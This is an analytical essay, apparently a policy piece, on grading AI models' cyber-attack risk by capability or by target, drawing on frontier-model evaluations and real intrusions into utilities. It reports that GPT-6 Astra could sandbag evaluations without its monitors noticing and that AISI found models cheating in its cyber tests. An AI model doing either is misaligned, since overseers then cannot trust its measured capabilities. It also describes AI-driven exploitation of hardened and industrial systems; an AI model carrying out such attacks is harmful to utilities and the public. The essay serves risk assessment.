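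Officials would have had trouble judging whether a particular model's operations were "powerful" or its range of targets "wide." In practice, the order avoided this problem by basing developers' reporting duties on training compute rather than capability. It set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models, to apply until the government could set better technical conditions.

### Why the scale runs opposite to the scoring of software flaws

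Capability-based grading rates a model as more hazardous when it can perform harder attacks. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale that security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, treats difficulty the opposite way and scores a flaw higher when it is easier to attack.

CVSS version 3.1 combines a score for a flaw's impact with a score for how easily an attacker can exploit it. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a machine over the internet, without a login or any action by the victim, has an impact score of 5.9. If the attack is simple, the ease score is 3.9 and the total is 9.8, which is rated Critical. If the attack is complex, the ease score falls to 2.2 and the total to 8.1, which is rated High. The water plant's factory password would score near the top of this scale if the login page were on the internet, but a model graded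 by task difficulty would get almost no credit for trying it.

The scales differ because their users make different decisions. A security team uses CVSS to decide how urgently to fix a flaw, and a flaw that is simple to exploit is urgent because many people can exploit it. An AI developer wants to know what a model adds to the abilities attackers already have. Attackers can already try factory passwords, so help with that adds little, while help with something only a few hundred people can do might add a lot.

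A capable model can also make a CVSS score misleading. A team that fixes vulnerabilities scored 9.8 this week and leaves those scored 8.1 until next month is relying partly on a shortage of attackers with the skill to exploit the second group. If anyone can ask a model to carry out those more complex attacks, that shortage disappears and both groups are equally urgent.

If "of all severity levels" in OpenAI's definition refers to CVSS levels, it requires the model to handle a broad range of flaws but not necessarily difficult ones, because many of the most severe flaws are easy to exploit. The difficulty would then have to come from the definition's other conditions, especially that the systems are hardened and the flaws are unknown.

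### Reasons to grade by skill

A developer can test a model's skill in an isolated laboratory before anyone has used that skill to do harm. Unlike target-based grading, the test doesn't require forecasts about attackers and victims.

A single skill also applies to many targets. A test on one copy of the shared remote-access program described earlier covers every organisation that uses it, including any left off lists of critical infrastructure. The result still holds if a power company later buys the program.

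Skill tests can show a developer where to put safeguards. The Forum recommends identifying bottlenecks, the steps where attackers usually get stuck, and testing whether the model gets past them significantly better than other available tools. It lists five abilities to check: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. If a model were exceptional at malware but ordinary at everything else, the developer could concentrate its filters and monitoring on requests for malware. The Forum advises against basing a grade on any single result, since an attacker may need several of these abilities together.

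The method also lets a company settle the grade before it considers safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 framework, describes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a separate Safeguards Report on how well the protections work.

Finally, skills usually improve in steps that a developer can watch, so a grade can give warning. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level. A company can't get this warning by counting victims, because the first sign of trouble may be a large attack.

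### What "hardened" and "significant" leave open

The measurement advantage of this approach depends on knowing what to measure, but the key terms in the thresholds have no agreed meaning. Some frameworks describe a well-protected target as "patched", others as "hardened" or as following "state of the art" security. The Forum concedes that there is limited consensus on best practice.

An office network might install updates within a week and require a code at every login, but have nobody watching for intruders at night. One tester might call it reasonably hardened, while another might say that any serious target would be monitored at night. If a model can attack this network from start to finish but fails against one that is monitored at night, whether that result counts towards High depends on whether the tester considers the first network reasonably hardened.

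The meaning of a threshold also changes over time. The Forum observes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. If defenders use AI to find and repair thousands of flaws, the systems that count as hardened will become harder to break. A developer that updates its test targets will then be applying a stricter threshold, even if the wording stays the same. If it keeps the old targets, it can compare new models with earlier ones, but passing the test will be weaker evidence that a model can break the systems attackers face.

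The term "significant uplift" has a similar problem. Frameworks also use "meaningful" and "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to decide how much uplift these words require. Suppose 2% of beginners can complete an attack with a search engine and 6% can with a model. The model has tripled their success rate, but 94% still fail. A company worried about large numbers of attackers might call that significant, while one worried about a single catastrophic attack might not. The Forum leaves open whether thresholds should count the combined effect of many novices or the help given to one attacker, and warns that such subjective terms make it hard to compare companies.

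Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) raised related objections, calling the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold "extremely high". He also objected to the word "automating", because a model might enormously increase what human hackers can do before it automates anything. The browser model described earlier is such a case, since it finds zero-days but needs an expert to work with it. Read literally, neither example in OpenAI's definition of High would cover it.

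The objection about automation is convincing, and the other companies' wordings show that the problem is avoidable. Anthropic's "enhance or automate" would cover the browser model. So would "meaningfully assist", from OpenAI's December 2025 explanation, if the expert used the model for a complex, stealthy intrusion. But OpenAI did not put that phrase into the framework.

The criticism that the Critical threshold is extremely high has held up less well as a prediction, because OpenAI placed a model there less than seventeen months later, but it is still a fair description of the wording. To qualify through zero-days, a model must meet every condition at once: the flaws must be unknown and of all severity levels, the systems must be many, hardened and critical, and no human may intervene. A model that met every other condition but needed a person to restart it twice a day would fail on a strict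 reading, although it would be hardly less dangerous.

Stein-Perlman thought that a badly placed cyber threshold might do limited damage. He argued that a company offering a model only through its own servers will probably notice small-scale misuse first and can then withdraw the model. This safeguard is weaker if someone steals the model or if the first serious misuse is a fast-spreading attack like NotPetya, and it does not apply to a model that anyone can download.

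Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted that OpenAI had dropped the Low and Medium levels of its earlier framework. Those levels triggered little, but they gave people a scale for thinking about gradual progress. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restores a lower step as Tier 1, which includes models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods. A model can therefore help with real attacks and stay in the lowest tier, as long as it doesn't remove the bottlenecks that keep those attacks from growing.

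## How well each grade can be measured

When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September 2026, it had tested how hard a task the model could perform. It had run several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring, and its experts had supervised longer trials on real products. An outside company, Irregular, also tested the model, and its results are harder to reconcile with the grade. Anyone grading by target has less evidence, because few testers have access to a power station's controls or even a good imitation of them.

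### The benchmark that Astra completed

The best-known score came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit (Lee and Brumley, *ExploitBench*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the set-up. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit.

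Few exploits work all at once, so ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. It defines 16 "capability flags", which are steps that the grading program can verify. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a paper on how AI agents perform in long exploitation tasks, lists them in five tiers. In the first tier, the model only reaches the faulty code, and in the second it makes the program misbehave. In the third, it gains limited control over memory inside V8. The fourth tier covers control over memory outside V8's protective boundary, and in the fifth the model runs code of its choice.

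OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ran code of the model's choice, the flaw scored 100%. Otherwise:

score for one flaw = different flags shown across the five attempts ÷ 16

The final score is the average over the 41 flaws. A model would score 56% on a flaw if it showed nine flags but never ran its own code, and 100% if it ran its own code once and failed completely four times.

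Astra scored 100% overall, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. About four months earlier, in May, Lee and Brumley had reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 18 of the 41 flaws.

A perfect score doesn't mean that Astra succeeds every time. Suppose a model has a 56% chance of success on each attempt, whichever flaw it is working on. It will succeed at least once in five attempts on about 98% of flaws, and it has roughly an even chance of a perfect score on all 41. Failed attempts hardly matter to an attacker who can keep trying on his own copy of the software, but they matter a great deal if each one might alert a defender.

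### Contamination

OpenAI warned that the 100% might be too high because of contamination, meaning the model had already seen test material during training. The 41 flaws are historical, and people have written about many such flaws online. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different old flaw in V8 and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench scores the result regardless of which flaw the model used, so a model can get full marks by recalling a flaw it saw in training.

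Stricter grading would have caught this case. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the system card, has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit. A success counts only if a separate AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. But matching a result to the right flaw is difficult. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for discovering flaws, could not do this accurately, so the company added an AI agent to check.

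OpenAI responded mainly by building a newer version of ExploitBench, which it says contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code much more often on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Contamination may have inflated the original score, but it can't explain the zero-days, because nobody had published anything about them for Astra to memorise.

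The new set will not stay clean for long, since its flaws are now public and later models can train on them. Private material stays clean longer. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 programs that its makers never released. But Astra solved 99.2% of its challenges within four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol, so the benchmark had almost no room to measure further improvement when OpenAI first reported it. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test made almost entirely of zero-days, has more room, since Astra solved 10 of its 22 challenges and Sol solved one.

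### Trials on a browser and an operating system

No ExploitBench score could establish the Critical grade by itself, because the benchmark supplies the flaw and OpenAI's definition requires the model to find unknown flaws in hardened systems or carry out a new attack from start to finish. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts watched for danger and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents working in parallel.

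In the browser trial, Astra had a working chain of exploits after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploits to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

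These trials are much closer to the definition of Critical than any benchmark, since the products were real, the flaws were unknown and nobody helped. But OpenAI reports the outcome for only one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires zero-days in "many" systems. OpenAI has also withheld the product names and configurations, for the good reason that some users may not have the fixes yet, so outsiders can't repeat the trials and the public has to rely on OpenAI's account.

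The definition also requires the systems to be "critical", but the summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement uses only "well-protected". The summary fits the evidence better, because OpenAI and Irregular tested Astra on browsers, operating systems, phones, databases and other general-purpose software, and OpenAI describes no test on a utility's controls. Yet OpenAI's system card lists disruption of industrial control systems among the catastrophes that Astra's safeguards must prevent.

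OpenAI could reply that hospitals and power companies run these programs too, but then the word "critical" no longer limits the definition. If "critical" means the specialised equipment that runs a plant, OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra meets that part of the definition.

### Irregular's results and the word "hardened"

Irregular, which tests AI models for offensive hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra before release. Its largest test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the systems keep the defences that make them hard to attack in practice, and the models aren't told where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table gives success rates by Irregular's predicted difficulty.

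| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra's improvement is large, but the scores don't consistently fall as difficulty rises. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this may be chance, but it also suggests that people are not very good at predicting what will be difficult for a model, which is a problem for a grade based on difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

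Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI paraphrases this finding a few paragraphs after describing its own successes against a hardened browser and operating system.

The two accounts can both be true because the tests differed. Irregular's browser challenge ran with the sandbox around web content switched off, so Astra completed only part of what a full attack would require under ordinary settings. OpenAI's second browser trial used the official release. OpenAI also gave Astra web access and concentrated 41 hours of work on one product, whereas Irregular spread its effort over 226 challenges without public internet access. With more time and tools, Astra might have solved an Elite challenge.

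Seven challenges are also too few to prove inability. If a model had a 20% chance of solving each one and tried each once, it would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

The rest of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "hardened". Irregular's report does not define "fully hardened", and OpenAI's experts realised only after Astra's first success that their hardened browser was missing some of its normal protections. If Irregular would call the official browser release fully hardened, OpenAI found an ability that Irregular's tests missed. If Irregular means something stronger, such as a system whose owner is also watching for intruders, OpenAI's trials don't test its claim. The published evidence doesn't show which meaning Irregular intended, so its report neither refutes the Critical grade nor independently confirms the most important part of it.

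On Irregular's evasion challenges, which matter for targets with active defenders, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but apparently no better at evasion.

### AISI's simulated networks

A browser trial tests one stage of an attack. AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt many steps without endangering anyone. Two of its ranges imitate corporate networks and one imitates an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first completed run on a range, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers a second model. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives results for the newest range. The table combines these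 results with AISI's from May 2026.

| Range | What it simulates | Design | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Corporate network | 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 7 steps | Newer version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10; no earlier model finished |
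| Zero Energy | Hardened network of a research company | No planted route to the goal | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. AISI concluded from the first successes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

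AISI built Zero Energy to fill that gap. Its result is directly relevant to OpenAI's grade, because a model can also reach Critical by carrying out a new end-to-end attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI told the models only what to obtain. Both Astra models did original research and built tools during the attack, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

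"Hardened" has a third meaning here. The simulated company, Zero Energy, had automatic protection on its machines and strict controls on administrators' accounts, but no staff watching for intruders. It had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

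Some of these differences make the test easier than a real attack, but others may not. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy is still the strongest outside support for Astra's Critical grade, because an independent body observed the whole attack and the previous model failed every time. It supports the grade for networks without a human security team.

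### Tests on industrial equipment

Cooling Tower comes closest to a target-based test among those AISI has described. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the IT sections before reaching the industrial ones. A few weeks later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so at least one model has managed both the IT and the industrial steps without defenders present.

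Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ran a more physical test and published the results in October 2026. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the AI models met all eight attack goals. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer network. In the last test, a model took administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it.

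The defences had some effect, though the models often found another way. Firewalls, divisions between parts of the network and security software on individual machines delayed the models or detected suspicious behaviour. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a model couldn't start a motor remotely because someone had set it to local control.

The results are better evidence of speed than of new kinds of attack. The models mostly used the devices' normal commands and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, but they combined work that used to take several specialists days. A person had to approve each use of a vulnerability and each action with a physical effect, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Booz Allen used two leading models but didn't name them, so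 readers can't use the results to grade a particular model.

The security company Frenos tested AI models on planning attacks rather than carrying them out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos gave ten models information about water and power systems and assessed their attack plans. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the best American model with freely downloadable weights did so in 5.2%. Some plans omitted essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos says the study does not show that AI can choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. A model that writes workable plans in 90% of attempts could therefore succeed in far fewer actual attacks.

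### AI-assisted attempts on real utilities

The one well-documented attempt to use AI against a utility took place in January 2026, when attackers used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, while breaking into several Mexican government organisations. According to Help Net Security's summary of an analysis by Dragos, an industrial security company, the AI surveyed the organisations' networks and picked out a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to the control systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached those systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but it did not build a new kind of exploit.

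Other attackers have got further. In the six months before October 2026, attacks disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing loss of pressure and flooding, and another attack stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI, but this is weak evidence that AI played no part, because victims usually can't see what software the attackers consulted while preparing.

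Attacks on industrial controllers suggest that tests of exploit-writing measure only part of the danger to utilities. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group American authorities believe is linked to Iran has been reaching controllers in water systems, energy companies and government facilities since at least March 2026 without using any exploit. The group extracted project files and altered the data that operators see. An attacker who can already reach a controller doesn't need a zero-day but may need to know which setting would damage the plant. He could learn that from a model that can't write a browser exploit.

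Kaspersky, a security company, expects this kind of help to increase. Industrial firms are asking public AI models about their technical problems, and Kaspersky believes attackers will eventually use the knowledge that builds up in those models. A developer could test this forecast by asking plant engineers to judge a model's advice about realistic faults.

### Why tests on targets are scarcer

A tester can make as many copies of a browser as he likes, all identical to the product the public uses. Industrial systems, however, vary from site to site. Two water plants may have different controllers, pumps and repair histories, so success against a model of one plant may not carry over to the other. Realistic equipment is also expensive to assemble. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a power-generation system that the Sans Institute, a training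 body, built for defenders to practise on, using close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines.

The tester must also reproduce the physical process. A command to close a valve is dangerous only if no safety device releases the pressure, so a test that stops at the command can't show whether it was dangerous. The tester can simulate the water, steam or electricity, but this requires engineers who understand the plant. The tester can also use real machinery, as Booz Allen and the Sans Institute did, but then a mistake can break the equipment or hurt someone. Booz Allen sensibly required a person to approve dangerous actions, so its test couldn't show what the models would have done alone.

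Even a perfect simulation of a target would not show the consequences of a real attack. Suppose a model opens the circuit breakers in a simulated substation. In a real substation, the same attack would be a nuisance if staff could close the breakers by hand within twenty minutes, but people may die if it damages a transformer that takes a year to replace and a hospital's backup generator fails. To tell these cases apart, an AI developer would need to know how many customers the substation serves, which spare parts the utility keeps and how long local hospitals can run without mains power. Utilities and hospitals hold most of that information, and they have good reason not to publish it.

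A developer could fill some of these gaps by working with a few utilities. The results would be detailed for those sites, but a target-based grade covers a whole class of targets, and the few utilities willing to take part are unlikely to represent the thousands of small water plants that lack the staff and money to do so.

### Repeatability and realism

Capability tests are easier to repeat. Irregular gave Astra and Sol the same set of challenges, so their results, 86 and 34, can be compared fairly under those conditions. AISI can also rerun Cooling Tower because the range is a simulation, but another laboratory would struggle to rebuild Booz Allen's factory.

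The same model can score differently under different test conditions. OpenAI adjusted its ExploitBench scoring to match the public version, which slightly raised scores. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. It has also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Two developers that report the same benchmark may have measured different things unless they used the same computing limit and checks for cheating.

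How realistic a target-based test is depends on which part of an attack it imitates. Astra broke the official release of a browser, the same program that people have on their own computers, whereas no real company or utility runs Zero Energy or Cooling Tower. But the browser trial couldn't test whether an attacker would get anyone to open the malicious page, or whether a security team would notice what happened next. Booz Allen's test was realistic about motors and controllers but less so about defenders, who could have acted during those 16 minutes.

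### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to assess the High level because they were saturated. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, another widely used benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so they failed to show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

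AISI tries to track progress by the time a human expert would need for a task. It estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time under a fixed token limit. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Doubling every 4.7 months would take models from three-hour tasks to twelve-hour tasks, the longest in AISI's set, in under ten months. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure.

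Building harder tests also takes time. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Target-based tests can saturate just as quickly, as Booz Allen's eight successes out of eight show, but saturation matters less for a target-based grade. If the grader only wants to know whether a model can disrupt a certain kind of plant, the test has answered that once the model succeeds reliably. A capability-based grade has to keep distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones, so it needs a new test each time the old one becomes easy.

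### What a failed test proves

Success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but failure may only mean that the tester stopped too soon. In AISI's early tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* argues that the point where an agent gives up is not the limit of its ability. A model can also fail by chance. One that can complete an attack one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time.

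A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In adversarial tests designed to make Astra evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI does not report that Astra held back in its cyber tests, but a low score from a model that can sandbag undetected is weaker evidence of inability than the same score from a model that can't.

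Failure on a target-based test is harder to interpret than failure on a capability-based one. If a model with enough time and tools can't write an exploit for a particular flaw, the tester knows which skill was missing. If it fails to disrupt a simulated water plant, the obstacle may have been an office login, an unfamiliar controller or a mistake in the simulation. In its first failure on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office side of the network, where a real attacker could have avoided the obstacle by buying a stolen password. A developer that wants to use such a failure as evidence of safety should restart the model past the point where it got stuck and see how far it goes.

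## When the two grades disagree

Grading by target and grading by capability both give a high grade to a hard attack on a critical target and a low grade to an easy attack on a minor one. They disagree about easy attacks on critical targets and hard attacks on minor ones. For each case below, suppose an AI model had carried out the attack alone and a developer had to grade the model on that evidence.

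### Four cases

The water plant with the factory-set password closely resembles a real case. In November 2023, hackers took control of a station belonging to the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania. Stanish (2023), in *Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa hacked by Iranian-backed cyber group*, reported that the station regulates water pressure for two townships and that an alarm went off immediately. Felton (2023), in *Cyberattack targets Aliquippa’s Municipal Water Authority*, reported that no customers lost water.

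The attack was part of a wider campaign by a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint advisory from the FBI and other agencies updated in December 2024, reports that the group logged in over the internet to industrial controllers that had a default password or none at all. The group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, including at least 34 in the water sector, replaced their control programs with ones that did nothing, and changed settings to keep the operators out.

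As with the hypothetical plant, the target-based grade would be high and the capability-based grade would be near the bottom of the scale. The attackers did need some knowledge of the equipment, though, because they wrote a separate replacement program for each type of device.

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, combined a hard task with a critical target. It spread between Windows computers using several zero-days, reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Both approaches would give it a high grade, though the target-based grade depends on how "critical" is defined. A list of critical sectors would probably include nuclear facilities, but a definition based on the loss of essential services might not, because nobody lost electricity or water when the centrifuges broke.

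Hacking the Nintendo Switch, a games console, was a hard task with a minor target. In April 2018, the security researcher Kate Temkin published a way to run unauthorised code on it, using a flaw in code built permanently into its main chip. Nintendo couldn't repair the consoles it had already sold. A capability-based grader would grade this high, because the flaw was new and console makers work hard to prevent this, while a target-based grader would grade it low because the target was a games console. But the same chip was also in tablets, so the skill and even the flaw itself applied beyond the console.

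The Iranian campaign can also illustrate the case of an easy task against a minor target. Food and drink manufacturers use the same controllers as water utilities. If one of the compromised devices had run a bottling line, the attackers would have used the same login and the factory might have lost a day's production. Both approaches would give that attack a low grade.

| Case | Target-based grade | Capability-based grade |
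|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa water authority | High | Low |
| Stuxnet | High, if the definition covers enrichment plants | High |
| Nintendo Switch | Low | High |
| Bottling line (hypothetical) | Low | Low |

### An attack that was both easy and hard

Some attacks don't fit any one of these combinations. On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, an attacker struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce heat and electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the attack on the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people.

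The attacker entered a wind farm through its remote-access device and took over a mobile router there. The router gave access to a private mobile network that the electricity distributor used to communicate with its equipment. On that network, the attacker found a controller belonging to the heating plant, logged in with the default password, and moved from there into the plant's control network. After a week of reconnaissance, the attacker stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators recovered quickly, and no customers lost heat or power.

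CERT Polska, a national incident response team, knows of no earlier attack by this route. Its reconstruction has eleven steps, and a grader who considered all of them would see a new kind of end-to-end attack. That nearly fits OpenAI's definition of Critical, but the definition specifies hardened targets, and this plant had a default password on one of its controllers. A grader who considered only the login to that controller would grade it no higher than the logins in the Iranian campaign. The target-based grade would be high in either case, even though the outage was short.

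### What the disagreement costs

One way to judge the two grades is to compare them with the harm a model adds. The expected-harm formula given earlier counts all attacks, including those that would have succeeded anyway. To isolate the model's contribution, subtract the success rate without the model. The calculation also has to treat each class of target separately, since a model may help a great deal against one class and not at all against another:

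added yearly harm = sum over target classes of [attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × loss per success]

Suppose there are two classes of target, weakly protected plants and hardened firms. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Weakly protected plants | Hardened firms |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 50 |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $40 million |
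| Success rate without a model | 2% | 0% |
| Success rate with Model A | 10% | 0% |
| Success rate with Model B | 12% | 5% |

Model A raises the success rate of attacks on plants by eight percentage points, which means 16 more successful attacks and $80 million more harm a year. Model B causes 20 more successful attacks on plants and an average of 2.5 more on firms. Each group adds $100 million of harm, for a total of $200 million.

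Only Model B crosses a threshold that requires success against hardened targets. A developer with no other threshold could release Model A without cyber safeguards, although Model A does 40% as much harm as Model B. Both models would cross a threshold based on attacks against plants, but that threshold would leave out half of Model B's harm.

Suppose the plants adopt better passwords, which limit both models to a 3% success rate there. Model A then adds only $10 million in harm, and Model B adds $110 million. This assumes the success rate without a model stays at 2%, though better passwords would probably lower that too. Model A's harm has fallen from 40% of Model B's to 9%, so the threshold for hardened targets now separates the dangerous model from the fairly harmless one. The threshold became more accurate because the plants improved their defences, not because either model changed.

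The formula assumes a model doesn't change the number of attempts. If either model made attacks on plants easy enough to double the attempts to 400, then under the original passwords Model A would add $180 million and Model B $320 million. Model A's share would rise to 56%, because the extra attackers would all go after the easy targets.

### When a capability grade triggers too late

A model that can break into only weakly protected systems will never cross a threshold that requires breaking into hardened ones, however many systems it enters. If those weakly protected systems run water plants, serious harm can begin before the grade triggers any safeguards.

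A developer probably can't avoid this problem by reading the threshold generously. OpenAI's High level also covers automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and a default password can officially be a vulnerability. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, the December 2023 version of the joint advisory, identifies this one as CVE-2023-6448 and notes that the agency had added it to its list of flaws attackers are known to exploit. But looking up a password in a manual is hardly "discovery" in the sense OpenAI seems to intend.

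A better reply from defenders of capability-based grading is that attackers who already succeed with default passwords don't need a model, so the model adds little. Recent Iranian activity partly supports this. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), another joint advisory, covers the Iran-linked group described earlier, which reaches controllers without exploits. At one site, the attackers kept most of the control program but added instructions that overrode those responsible for safe operation. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. A group with these skills has less to gain from a model than a beginner does.

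The attacker in the Mexican intrusion described earlier had more to gain. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that this attacker, who had broken into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. After picking out the management interface, Claude read the supplier's documentation, compiled lists of default and utility-specific passwords, and tried them automatically.

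None of the passwords worked, but one probably would have if the interface had been protected as badly as the controllers in the Iranian campaign. The model's skill would have been the same either way, so a capability grade couldn't have distinguished a failed attempt from an intrusion into a city's water system.

### How well water, power and health systems are protected

The size of the late-trigger error depends on how many important systems have weak defences. The EPA Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US environmental regulator, raised cybersecurity concerns about American drinking water systems in its *Management Implication Report* (2024). According to WaterISAC's *EPA Report* (2024), the review covered 1,062 water systems, each serving more than 50,000 people, and looked for weaknesses without trying to break in. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 97 of the systems,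 serving more than 26 million people, had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities, and another 211 had less serious ones. Together they make up 29% of the systems reviewed.

More recent findings suggest the problem persists. In February, the EPA (2026) announced that it had found vulnerabilities at 277 water systems during 2025, including some in the technology that controls treatment, and had worked with the utilities to fix them. In May, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Funds* (2026) warned that water systems would remain at risk without investment in resilience.

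These figures don't translate directly into a success rate. An external review can't detect a weak password on an internal controller, and a visible flaw may not give an attacker access to the pumps. The 2024 review also left out small utilities. Aliquippa's authority has 6,615 customers, according to Hopewell Township's *Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa*, so it was almost certainly too small to be included.

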